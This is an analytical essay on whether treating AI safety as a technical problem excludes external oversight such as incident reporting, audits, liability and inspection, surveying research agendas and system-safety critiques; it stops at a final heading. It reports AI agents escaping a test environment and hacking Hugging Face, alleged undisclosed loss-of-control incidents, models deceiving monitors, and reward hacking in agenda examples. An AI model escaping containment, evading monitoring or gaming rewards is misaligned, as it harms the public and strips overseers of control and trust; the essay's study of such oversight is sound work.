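# Does treating AI safety as a technical problem exclude outside, non-technical oversight from safety work?

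## The question and its terms

AI safety is the field of research that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the work called AI safety treats safety as a property of a machine-learning model that engineers build in during training or measure in tests. Laws, inspections and lawsuits can also reduce harm from AI. People disagree about whether work on these belongs to AI safety, and about whether the answer matters in practice.

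California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, makes the dispute concrete. It requires the companies that train the largest AI models to report serious incidents to a state agency. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened: someone steals or tampers with a model and people die or get hurt, a developer loses control of a model with the same result, or a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1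 billion in property damage, from a single event. The only kind of incident that requires no actual harm is a model using deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

People had to write that definition, and now they have to find out whether it works. In July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports for the news site Mission Local that an official of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI,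 considers it "far from clear" whether the hack met the threshold, and notes that New York and Illinois have copied the same definition into their own laws. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the same hack was reportable in Europe, though future ones may not be. Researchers could next ask whether near misses should count, or how many reports a state agency can usefully read.

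Whether that researcher is doing AI safety research depends on how AI safety is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares several definitions and defends the broadest, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. A study of incident reporting easily meets that definition. It probably also qualifies if AI safety means preventing catastrophes, since the California law is almost entirely about them. It does not qualify if AI safety means applying engineering methods to AI, a definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini say also excludes licensing proposals. They also quote the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, which defines AI safety as "an area of machine learning research". They cite this as a sign of how common the broad view is, but read literally it would exclude any study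 of a reporting law. Whether the study counts therefore depends much more on the methods a definition allows than on the size of the harm it covers.

Even the broad definition, the most inclusive available, could exclude some work on accountability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard accountability as aimed mainly at justice for people whom AI has harmed, and only secondarily at preventing harm. A study of how victims might win compensation could then fall outside AI safety, unless its author argued that the threat of having to pay makes developers more careful.

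Another reason for the disagreement is that people have learned the word "safety" from different sources. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls it a boundary object, a term that several communities can share without agreeing on a definition. Wang gives two American policy documents as examples. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights put audits by independent institutions under the heading of safety, while SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, concerned mass casualties and very large financial losses. Someone who came to the subject through the Blueprint might take it for granted that a reporting law is safety work.

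Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that more than vocabulary is at stake, because a field's boundaries shape what its members read, whom they work with and which of them policymakers treat as experts. Critics of the technical framing build on this argument. Their opponents see the framing as a division of labour, in which researchers specialise by skill and nothing is lost by leaving the rest to other fields.

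### Models and machine-learning methods

A model is a mathematical function that uses a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, to calculate an answer from text or images. A computer sets the weights through training, rather than a person writing them by hand. It runs the model on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT starts by learning to predict the next fragment of text. California's law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

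ML methods are machine-learning work on models, and safety researchers can use them to intervene at several points, the earliest of which is training. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training examples, or they can train the finished model further on answers that people prefer. In the most common form of this further training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred kind more likely. This helps because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, people often find it easier to judge whether an answer is good than to write a good one.

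Evaluation means running the model on chosen tasks and scoring the results. An evaluator might check whether it will produce instructions for making a dangerous chemical. In red-teaming, a form of evaluation, testers pose as ill-intentioned users and try to draw out harmful behaviour. These tests show only how a model behaves under test conditions, which is a serious limitation if it might behave differently elsewhere. Interpretability research tries to overcome this limitation by examining the calculations between input and output, in the hope of working out how the model arrives at an answer. Once the model is running, monitoring software screens its inputs and outputs and blocks or flags anything suspicious.

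The *technical framing* is the view that AI safety is a property of a model or its software and should be secured with ML or other computational methods. Someone can use all of these methods without holding this view. For example, an engineer who trains models to refuse dangerous requests may also believe that the country needs inspectors.

OpenAI and California's attorney general explained the July hack differently, which shows how much framing affects what looks like a cause. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company was working to "understand and address misaligned model activity", a challenge he said every major laboratory had identified. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from a developer's instructions or goals. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, quoted in the Los Angeles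 Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" and fast development over safety. These explanations could both be true, and both men speak for a party to a lawsuit. Some of what OpenAI publishes also goes beyond technical remedies. According to the Los Angeles Times, its chief executive and chief scientist have compared AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws.

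### What external oversight consists of

External oversight is scrutiny of a developer or deployer by people it does not control. A deployer is an organisation that puts a model to use, such as a hospital or a bank.

In an audit, an outsider checks a company's systems, records or claims against a standard and reports the result. Under licensing, a company needs permission before it trains or releases a model, and the authority can refuse. An inspector has legal power to enter premises, look at records and question staff, so the company does not choose what to show. Incident reporting requires the developer to notify an agency when something goes wrong, and the agency can then look for patterns across companies or warn others. California's Office of Emergency Services runs an online portal for these reports, and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* invites both developers and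 members of the public to file them in confidence.

Liability lets courts make developers pay for harm, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face hack rests on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which are not specific to AI. He is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation and the surrender of any resulting profits, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Finally, whistleblower protection forbids companies to punish employees who disclose certain dangers. According to the California Legislature's analysis of a late draft of SB 53, an employee is protected only with reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a critical risk, or that the developer has made false or misleading statements about managing such risks.

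Legal power can matter because it requires a company to hand over information it has not volunteered. In September 2026, Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to provide information. According to Xinhua's summary, Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed 27. No court has ruled on these allegations.

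Some outsiders have no legal power. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes how the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish. The accusation required a published promise and someone willing to check it, but no access to a model.

### Who does the work, and by what means

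"External" and "not machine learning" are separate properties, the first concerning who does the work and the second what kind of work it is. They are easy to confuse because the standard examples of oversight, a court or an inspector, have both. Institutional measures are rules, duties, organisational practices and legal consequences, as opposed to changes in a model, and a company can adopt many of them without involving outsiders.

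| | ML methods | Institutional measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the developer** | Alignment training, which adjusts a model so that it behaves as its developer intends | A company's safety culture, such as whether staff can delay a release |
| **Outside the developer** | A third party's tests of a model | A regulator's inspection |

The dispute about exclusion mainly concerns external institutional work, such as inspection, incident reporting and liability. Distinguishing this work from outside technical testing and from research on companies' internal safety teams avoids much confusion. If a critic complains that AI safety has no room for outsiders, a defender can fairly reply that independent groups test models for dangerous abilities. That reply doesn't settle whether a study of a regulator's powers would count as safety work. Pointing to research on how to organise a safety team inside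 a company doesn't settle it either, since the company remains in charge of the team.

The grid is rough. An isolated test environment like the one the OpenAI agents escaped from is ordinary computer security, so it is technical without being machine learning. Work in one cell can also depend on work in another. A developer can hardly report that a model has deceived it unless its monitoring catches the deception, so part of California's reporting duty depends on the quality of ML work. Technical work can also depend on institutional rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor new models while they are still training and evaluating them. The work required by such a rule would be largely technical, but deciding what to require and checking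 whether companies comply would still be external institutional work.

### What "exclusion" could mean

People who say that the technical framing excludes external oversight may mean different things, and evidence for one of these claims often does not support another.

*Omission from scope* means that a kind of work is left out of how the field is defined. If outside, non-technical oversight is omitted in this way, widely used definitions and research agendas should have no place for incident reporting or liability, and reviewers for an AI safety conference should reject a good paper on SB 53 as off topic. Stated definitions are not quite enough to settle the question. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept that members of a field believe they apply from the one that governs their decisions in particular cases. Researchers could describe their field as the prevention of all harm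 from AI and still, in practice, accept only papers that include experiments on models.

*Separate labelling* means that people do the work and value it, but call it something else, usually governance, policy or ethics. If so, we would expect the same organisations to support both kinds of work, and people to move between them without losing standing. The labels used around SB 53 are mixed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of the law's implementation for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents its subject as AI governance. *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* appeared in a newsletter with "safety" in its name, the AI Safety Newsletter, but described incident reporting as a priority for "governing AI systems".

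Labelling oversight as something other than safety may be harmless. Structural engineers do not usually regard running a city's building inspectorate as structural engineering, and cities employ inspectors anyway. The more serious charge is *under-investment*, meaning that external oversight gets less money, talent or attention than it otherwise would because it does not count as safety. This is much harder to establish, because it requires some idea of how much work would be worthwhile. A short list of researchers is weak evidence by itself, since a small field may be the right size, or lawyers and political scientists may be doing the work without being counted as AI safety researchers. The charge would be more plausible if funders of AI safety rejected strong proposals on oversight for being the wrong kind of project, and the applicants then found no money elsewhere.

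The question also implies that the technical framing *causes* the exclusion. All three kinds of exclusion could exist even if it doesn't. Machine-learning researchers may have filled the field for other reasons and then defined it by what they knew how to do, in which case the definition reflects who was already there. If the framing is a cause, the narrow definition should come before the narrow pattern of work, and changing the definition should change what people study and fund, even when the researchers, their skills and the available money stay the same. A funder could test this by broadening its definition of AI safety to include oversight and advertising the change. If it was already receiving strong proposals on oversight and went on rejecting them at the same rate, the definition was probably not the obstacle.

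## What research agendas include under AI safety

Researchers who want to shape a field often publish an agenda, a list of the problems they think it should work on. Agendas are mainly evidence about omission from scope, because their authors have to choose what to list and often explain what they have left out. Authors who name work such as incident reporting but leave it to lawyers or political scientists are labelling it separately, though a sensible division of labour would look the same. Unexplained omissions are harder to interpret, since authors who leave out inspectors may think them irrelevant or may just know nothing about them.

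### From law and economics to machine-learning accidents

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016, first published in AI Magazine in 2015), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark called the research they proposed "by necessity interdisciplinary". Although Russell is a computer scientist and Tegmark a physicist, the three listed economics and law before computer science in their short-term priorities. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter in support.

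"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" includes legal questions about external oversight. It asks what legal framework would best secure the safety benefits of self-driving cars, since manufacturers that halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks for the lives saved. It also mentions a proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission and asks whether governments could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. Its criteria for judging AI policies include whether anyone can verify compliance, whether the policy reduces risk, and whether it can adapt as circumstances change. A researcher studying the reporting threshold in SB 53 could use these criteria almost unaltered.

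The agenda shows that prominent scientists were willing to put legal and technical research on one list, but it doesn't quite show that they regarded law as part of AI safety. "Robust and beneficial" is a wider aim than "safe", and the agenda also covers unemployment and basic income. Its question about liability is at least as much about protecting useful products from lawsuits as about making manufacturers careful.

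A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) addressed a much narrower subject, accidents. It defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a machine-learning system when its designers specify the wrong objective function (the formula that training is meant to maximise), take too little care over the learning process, or make other errors in implementing machine learning. Under this definition, every accident is caused by a mistake in machine learning. The paper also gives a looser definition, in which an accident is any case where a system built for some task produces harmful and unexpected results. A hospital that installed a diagnostic model without training its staff might have an accident in the looser sense, but not in the stricter sense unless someone had also made a mistake in the machine learning.

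The rest of the paper follows the stricter definition and sorts safety problems by where the design process went wrong, using an office-cleaning robot as the example. In the first group, the designer has written down the wrong objective. The robot may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). In the second group, the designer can recognise good behaviour, but checking it often is impractical. A robot that has to tell rubbish from lost property can't ask people about every item, so it has to learn to behave well from limited feedback, a problem called scalable oversight. The remaining two problems arise even when the objective is right, because the robot learns badly. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting (unsafe exploration), or clean an office with harsh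 chemicals that worked on a factory floor (distributional shift).

The paper's discussion of side effects shows what it takes to turn a worry like this into a technical problem. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising the robot according to how far the room is from its initial state. That would make the robot resist all change, including changes that people make. It might be better to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still, although standing still is not harmless for a robot carrying something heavy. They also consider penalising "empowerment", the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future state, which is roughly how precisely the agent can control its surroundings. This would miss some very dangerous situations. If a robot can either press a button or not, the button adds at most one bit of empowerment, even if pressing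 it cuts off the electricity to a million homes.

All these proposals try to solve the problem by shaping the goals the robot is trained to pursue. The office's owner could also keep the robot out of the server room, and an inspector could check that the owner had done so, but neither measure would solve the problem as the paper defines it. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later reexamined the paper in light of real accidents.

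"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, focuses on accidents, but under the heading "Related Problems in Safety" it also lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy, and describes research on these topics as urgent and promising. The paper takes fairness to mean preventing machine-learning systems from discriminating, security to mean understanding what an attacker can do to such a system, and policy to mean predicting and responding to the economic and social consequences of machine learning. It seems to leave the study of AI's effects on society to other researchers. Scrutiny of the companies that build AI doesn't clearly fit under any of the six topics, and the paper doesn't assign it to anyone.

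In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind, an AI laboratory, took the same approach further. They wrote approvingly of recent efforts to turn concerns about AI "into technical problems on which we can make direct progress", and cited Russell and colleagues' agenda as an example. That description fits the agenda's computer-science parts but leaves out the economics and the law.

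Leike and colleagues built eight small test environments, each a grid of at most ten by ten squares in which a simulated agent moves. The agent learns to maximise a reward it can see, while a second score, hidden from it, measures what the researchers want. In one environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. It has to cross a square that freezes it half the time, and a frozen agent keeps losing points until the episode ends after 100 steps. It can take a detour to press a button that disables the freezing. Pressing the button earns more reward, but the freezing represents people interrupting the agent, which the researchers want it to allow. They therefore calculate the hidden score only from episodes without an interruption, in which the detour only wastes steps. They tested two learning algorithms of the time. Both learned to collect the visible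 reward fairly well but did badly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the reward.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" includes human oversight only as a feature of its test environments. In the "absent supervisor" environment, a random draw decides whether a supervisor is present, and the agent loses points for stepping on a certain square only if one is. The aim is to train an agent that behaves the same way whether or not it is supervised. The paper does not address who the supervisor works for or what happens if the supervisor is negligent. It illustrates the problem with the diesel emissions scandal, in which manufacturers sold cars that misled the authorities by behaving differently when they detected a test. The gridworld has an agent that can mislead its supervisor, but no counterpart to the manufacturer.

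"AI Safety Gridworlds" also lists safety problems it omits, such as interpretability and formal verification. The reason it gives is that these were harder to represent in a grid, not that they mattered less. All the omissions it names are technical, so the paper contains no sign that institutional questions were considered and set aside.

### Social scientists and institutions in technical agendas

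In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argue that machine-learning researchers lack the training to study the people whose judgments AI systems learn from. They name political science among the relevant disciplines and law as an adjacent field. But they have a more specific role in mind for social scientists than the title suggests, and they explain it using a training method called debate.

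In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. Irving and Askell hope that the best strategy in this game is to tell the truth, but that depends on the judges. Debate might help good judges reach correct answers that nobody could find unaided, but biased judges might reward arguments that appeal to their biases. AI systems in 2019 could not yet argue well enough to test this, so Irving and Askell propose using people as the debaters. In one informal trial at OpenAI, two people who understood quantum computing debated how fast a quantum computer could solve a certain kind of logical problem, with one of them trying to deceive the judges. All the judges identified the honest debater, though Irving and Askell present the trial as an illustration, not as data.

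In "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists," Irving and Askell would like social scientists to find out whether good judges can be told apart from bad ones, whether training or teamwork improves them, and whether skill in judging one subject carries over to another. The project might eventually need tens of thousands of people. In a post with the same title on OpenAI's website, they announced that the company was hiring full-time social scientists for these experiments.

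Irving and Askell's agenda widened the range of people who could do AI safety research more than the range of problems they could work on. A political scientist could join to study the people who judge debates, but not the regulators who oversee companies. Policy is mainly a fallback. If experiments show early on that an alignment method doesn't work, Irving and Askell write, there will be more time to try other methods or to slow down dangerous development through policy.

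*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives more attention to institutions. It defines its field as machine-learning research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and rare risks. This definition is as narrow as the Georgetown centre's, but it is easier to defend because the paper calls the field "ML safety" rather than "AI safety". The paper divides the field into four problems. The first three are robustness (withstanding unusual events and attacks), monitoring (detecting hazards) and alignment (giving systems the right objectives). The first version, from September 2021, calls the fourth "external safety", and later text calls it "systemic safety".

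*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* defines external safety as using machine learning to reduce risks in how people handle machine-learning systems, which is different from external oversight. For example, machine learning could detect cyberattacks and repair insecure code. It could also help political leaders and military command centres make better decisions by forecasting events and pointing out considerations they had overlooked. The paper supports the second example with the Cold War, when nuclear weapons worked reliably and misunderstandings still nearly led to disaster. It argues that reliable systems will not ensure safety "if the institutions that steer ML systems make poor decisions". The paper therefore recognises institutions as a possible source of danger, but the remedy it proposes is to give them better software.

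Elsewhere in the paper, institutions again appear mostly as users of ML tools. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some future systems will need operators like those of nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, which have very good safety records in hazardous work. They suggest that researchers build detectors that warn such operators of anomalies without raising so many false alarms that people ignore them. They also say that tools to help regulators audit the industry could become part of the field. This is the closest the paper comes to external oversight, though it concerns the tools regulators use rather than the powers they have.

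Hendrycks and colleagues openly leave policy and governance work to others, though they write that it "will be integral to safe deployment". They concentrate on ML experiments because they expect most of their readers to be ML researchers. This is probably the clearest statement in any of these agendas of the division of labour between technical and governance work.

They also argue that regulation is unreliable, which goes further than a division of labour requires. Competition may push companies and regulators to take shortcuts. Boeing designed the 737 MAX unsafely to keep up with its competitors and pressured inspectors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. They add that strong regulation almost always arrives after a catastrophe. They conclude that researchers should develop safety methods early, which would make safe systems cheaper to build and let regulators set higher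 standards. This is reasonable, but if inspectors failed because Boeing could pressure them, research on making inspectors harder to pressure also seems worthwhile, and the paper doesn't propose any.

They also cite Volkswagen's evasion of emissions tests as evidence that there are sometimes incentives to evade monitoring, and they warn that advanced AI systems might acquire such incentives during training. Two agendas took a well-known case of companies deceiving regulators and drew from it a lesson about models deceiving people. The analogy is fair, and it also shows how a question about overseeing companies can become a question about how models behave without anyone having argued that the first question is unimportant.

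### Audits and incident reporting in recent agendas

By 2024, research on tools for auditors and regulators had its own agenda. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) distinguishes this research from AI safety. It defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI, and *technical* AI governance as technical work that supports this. The paper groups open problems under six headings: assessing systems, giving outsiders access to them, verifying claims about them, securing them, turning principles and legal requirements into workable procedures, and monitoring the wider AI industry. These problems include how to let outsiders examine a company's training data without exposing private information, and how to make audits themselves verifiable.

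Reuel and colleagues distinguish their subject from AI safety and alignment because it does not aim to improve the safety of AI systems directly. They exclude technical work with that aim unless it supports governance. For example, their catalogue includes research on models that resist tampering, since a government has more options if criminals can't easily modify a published model. An AI safety researcher might study the same technique to make the model safer. This scheme classifies research by its purpose, and much of the work could fit either category.

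This is a clear case of separate labelling, and it comes from people sympathetic to oversight. They also warn against techno-solutionism, the reliance on technical fixes alone for complex social problems, and acknowledge that many governance problems may need mainly non-technical solutions. They leave those to the rest of AI governance, in fields such as law, political science and economics. They mention Allan Dafoe's 2018 agenda for AI governance, which concentrates on topics such as unemployment, inequality, the balance of power between countries, and races to develop AI. A student who wanted to work on inspection could therefore find some relevant reading, but much of it would not be labelled as safety.

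A year later, researchers put much of the same technical work back under that heading. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of that meeting, covers only technical AI safety research and explicitly excludes AI policy research. It emphasises that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for AI's overall safety.

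Within this limit, the contributors included much that earlier agendas had left out. They want researchers to design secure facilities where outside auditors can test a model. Ideally, these would be double-blind, so that the auditor could not directly access the model's parameters and the developer could not find out exactly which tests the auditor ran. They also want research on how to make audit results count in decisions about risk. The contributors cite Reuel and Bucknall on this subject. Stephen Casper and Yoshua Bengio helped write both documents, so some of the same people classed this research as technical governance in 2024 and as AI safety in 2025.

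The 2025 document also has a section on system safety, a discipline with a long history in aviation and nuclear power. If a company discovers worrying behaviour in a model, the risk depends partly on whether staff have a way to report it to senior managers. The document therefore includes an organisation's processes and incentives among the things that safety researchers should assess, along with human error and insider threats. This mostly concerns how a developer manages itself, however, and someone who thinks developers need outside supervision won't regard better internal procedures as a substitute. Two further sections cover monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem and research on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to adapt to changes caused by AI.

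The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), makes societal resilience one of its four main areas because, the contributors explain, growing numbers of accidents and cases of misuse had shown that prevention alone is not enough. Resilience includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can easily obtain the ingredients of a biological weapon, and repairing software vulnerabilities faster. It also includes incident reporting, which is listed among the priorities that cut across every kind of risk. One section covers infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. The contributors also call for infrastructure to notify external authorities when a company's internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold.

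AI policy research is still out of scope, but the boundary is unclear. A project to design a shared database of incidents would presumably qualify. A study of whether SB 53 should require companies to report near misses is just as relevant to incident reporting, but it looks like policy research. The volume also contains a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs. For each principle, it describes technical practices and the governance context in places such as the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. Technical and institutional questions seem hard to separate when researchers start from a practical problem.

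In the executive summary of the 2026 document, the contributors write that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" for developers. Critics of the technical framing could cite this admission. If the contributors are right, how to create such incentives is among the more valuable questions a safety researcher could study, yet the document's scope excludes much of the research that would answer it. The contributors could reply that they wrote a technical agenda for technical researchers and said so on the first pages. That is a good defence of the document, but whether it also defends the field depends on whether somebody else has written an agenda for the excluded research and whether anyone is funding it.

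Reviews of evidence tend to have a wider scope than works that propose research. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and many governments support. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) synthesizes research on "technical and non-technical risk management practices". In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the chapter on risk management covers both institutional and technical challenges, with separate sections on risk management practices, technical safeguards, open-weight models (which anyone can download) and societal resilience. The section on technical safeguards and monitoring takes up 12 of roughly 50 pages, and the one on risk management practices takes up 15. Page counts are a crude measure, particularly because risk management includes technical testing, but the choice of sections suggests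 a view of AI safety that includes more than work on models.

### Whether the scope has widened

The table below compares the agendas using the four cells of the grid. The first two columns cover ML and other technical methods, and the last two cover institutional measures. The earlier authors seldom say who should carry out the technical work, so it appears in the first column unless they mention outside testers. "Absent" means that the authors neither treat something as a problem to work on nor assign it to anyone else.

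| Agenda | Technical work on systems | Technical testing by outsiders | Practices inside the developer | External institutional work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Included | Absent | Professional ethics only | Included, such as liability and enforceable policy |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Included | Absent | Absent | "Policy" left to others; inspection of developers absent |
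| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | Included | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Irving and Askell, 2019 | Included, with experiments on people | Absent | Absent | Policy mentioned as a fallback |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Included | Audit tools a possible addition | Operators mentioned as users of ML tools | Left to others |
| Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | Left to AI safety, unless it supports governance | Included | No category of its own | Mostly left to the rest of AI governance |
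| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Included | Included | Included | Policy research excluded; resilience included |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Included | Included | Included | Policy research excluded; incident reporting included |

The scope has widened in the two middle columns. Around 2016, a researcher who designed secure access for auditors or studied how a company escalates bad news would have found little in these agendas to support calling that work AI safety. Both kinds of work now appear in a document with more than 100 contributors.

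The last column shows no such steady trend. From 2016 on, the agendas gradually broaden, from almost nothing in this column to incident reporting and resilience. But the 2015 agenda included liability and the enforcement of policy, which researchers then dropped and later only partly restored. Neither reading deserves much weight, because both depend on a handful of documents and the 2015 agenda wasn't strictly about safety.

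Much of the variation may come from the agendas' different purposes. Russell and Tegmark, who included law and economics in their own agenda, also sat on the committees behind both editions of the Singapore Consensus, which exclude policy research. They probably had not come to think law unimportant. A large international group may find it easier to agree on how to test a model than on how to regulate companies, and the participants in Singapore included employees of those companies and officials of rival governments. If so, the scope is narrow partly because the participants needed to agree, and it is weaker evidence of what they take AI safety to be.

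Agendas are also a poor guide to what researchers do, because nobody is obliged to follow them. Amodei and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both write that they strongly support work on policy, but writing this takes little effort. Researchers may have studied liability throughout this period without any agenda that recommended it, and the sections on incident reporting in the newest documents may lead to very little work.

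The scope of a research agenda matters more when it determines who gets funding. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is intended to inform research funding, and its contributors include staff of the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes for AI safety or security and of the European Union's AI Office. If a funder copied its scope into a call for proposals, a team designing software for sharing incident reports could apply, but a team of lawyers studying which incidents companies should have to report might not be eligible, even though the software would be of little use without an answer to their question. The lawyers would lose nothing if a governance funder supported them instead, but research agendas don't show how often that happens.

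## Whether safety belongs to the model or the whole system

Most agendas that focus on models omit institutional work without arguing against it. Some critics think this focus rests on a mistake about what safety is. In their view, asking whether a model is safe is like asking whether a medicine is safe without mentioning the dose or the patient. They draw on system safety, the engineering discipline of controlling hazards across a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators.

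### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sets out the argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She begins with accidents in which every component worked. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as they normally would. The software engineers understood such signals to mean that the spacecraft had landed, so their software shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not worked out all the ways the two could interact.

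In engineering, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function. By that definition, nothing on the lander failed, and more reliable legs would not have saved it. Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a hospital orders a model that summarises patients' records and omits normal test results, and the model does this perfectly. A doctor who sees no mention of a blood test may assume the result was normal when the laboratory never did the test.

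Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property, which means it depends on how a system's parts fit together and no part has it by itself. An engineer can't tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining a single valve. She considers statements about the valve's safety meaningless without information about where the plant uses it.

Leveson distinguishes safety from reliability, which she defines as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. An engineer can estimate that probability for a valve on a test bench. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning events that involve an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A gun fired in an empty desert may be both reliable and safe, but firing it in a crowded shopping centre would be unsafe even though the gun is just as reliable. Leveson admits that this is a slight simplification,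 since conditions such as excessive heat can make a component less reliable.

Reliability and safety can also conflict. If engineers strengthen a pressure tank, it will burst less often, but a burst may do more damage because the pressure inside will be higher.

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Accidents can happen when every component meets its requirements.
2. The safety of a system therefore depends on how its components interact with one another and with their surroundings.
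3. High reliability in a component is neither sufficient nor necessary for the system to be safe.
4. An AI model is a component of a larger system, which includes the people who use it.
5. Work on models alone therefore cannot establish that the system is safe.

Each of these steps is hard to dispute, but the conclusion is modest because it leaves open how far work on the model could reduce the danger. Like wearing a seat belt, such work can be well worth doing even if it is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety.

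### Reliable models in unsafe systems

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology criticized the first International AI Safety Report a week after its publication. He objected to its definition of safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs" and to its glossary, in which a system includes models and other components, such as filters and user interfaces, but not users. He argued that anyone who draws the system's boundary there will tend to overlook remedies such as staff training, working protocols and bans.

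Dobbe uses facial recognition to show that reliability is not sufficient for safety. As the technology becomes more accurate, people with malicious intentions can use it more effectively to marginalise particular individuals or groups. Dobbe also argues that reliability is not necessary, using the example of weather prediction in aviation. AI models sometimes get the weather wrong, which may be costly, but flying remains safe because real-time measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes.

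The facial recognition example fits awkwardly with Leveson's 2011 definitions, because the harm is deliberate and an accident has to be unplanned. It fits better with the definition in *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), which treats safety as freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable. Under either definition, it is a strong example for critics of the technical framing. A more accurate model would make the harm worse, so the remedy probably has to address who may use the technology and for what.

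The weather example is less helpful to them. Flying can be safe despite bad forecasts because a trained pilot can notice that a forecast is wrong and has time to respond. It might not be safe if most forecasts were wrong, and an aircraft with no pilot would need better ones. How reliable a model has to be depends on what else can catch its mistakes.

Dobbe still sees a role for work on the model, but he wants engineers to state safety goals for the whole system first and then translate them into requirements for each component, including the model. For example, an airline could decide how much warning of a storm its pilots need and then work out how accurate the forecasts must be. This is difficult for a general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT, because its developer doesn't know whether customers will use it to plan holidays or to prescribe drugs. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose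 AI" an oxymoron and suggests that many users with safety-critical tasks would do better with simpler models built for those tasks.

That conclusion seems too strong. A steelmaker doesn't know which building a beam will end up in either. It publishes the load the beam can bear, and the builder's engineers use that figure to design a safe building. The difficulty with large language models is that nobody yet knows how to write a comparable specification for them. Their uses are far more varied than a beam's, and even their developers do not understand well how they work.

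### What the model isn't told

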